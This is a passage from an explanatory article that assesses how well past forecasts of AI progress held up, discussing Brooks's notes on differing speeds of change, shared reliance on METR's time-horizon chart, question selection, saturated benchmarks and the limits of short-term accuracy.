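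Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people often assume one speed for all of them. Software forecasts fit this pattern too. The mathematics milestones Cotra forecast arrived early, but the AI wedding planner she forecast did not. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

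Physical technology can still grow exponentially. Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Total launches grew about 38% a year, which he calls phenomenal for a complex technology. At that rate, they double in just over two years, seven times as long as METR's time horizon currently takes to double. Even if robotics grew as fast as Falcon 9 launches, a forecast that applied the software rate to robots would be far too early.

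### How much does the record prove?

These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. If five forecasters erred independently, and each was equally likely to predict progress that was too slow or too fast, all five would be too slow only 3% of the time. But Cotra, Greenblatt, Schrittwieser and the AI Futures Project all used METR's chart, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt's and Lifland's judgement. Their errors in 2026 arose mostly because the faster trend that began in 2024 continued. If it had faded, most of them would have predicted progress that was too fast.

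Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. That was sensible, but a published scorecard therefore excludes some of the worst guesses. Cotra points out that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI to reach. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not prove them wrong if governments had slowed AI.

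Even a well-chosen question can become impossible to score once models get near the top of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so none of these tests can measure much further progress. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. METR's longer tasks helped, but predictions made about the old test now have to be scored on a new one.

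A forecast can also succeed for reasons its author did not foresee. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, the year large language models became widely accepted as the next big thing. He says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. Similarly, *AI 2027* was nearly right about OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but this does not confirm its account of how AI will automate research, since many scenarios in which AI products become popular would produce the same revenue.

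Accuracy over one year has so far been little help in judging who is right over the longer term. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly but think those scores are a poor guide to when AI could replace human workers, so more years of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.
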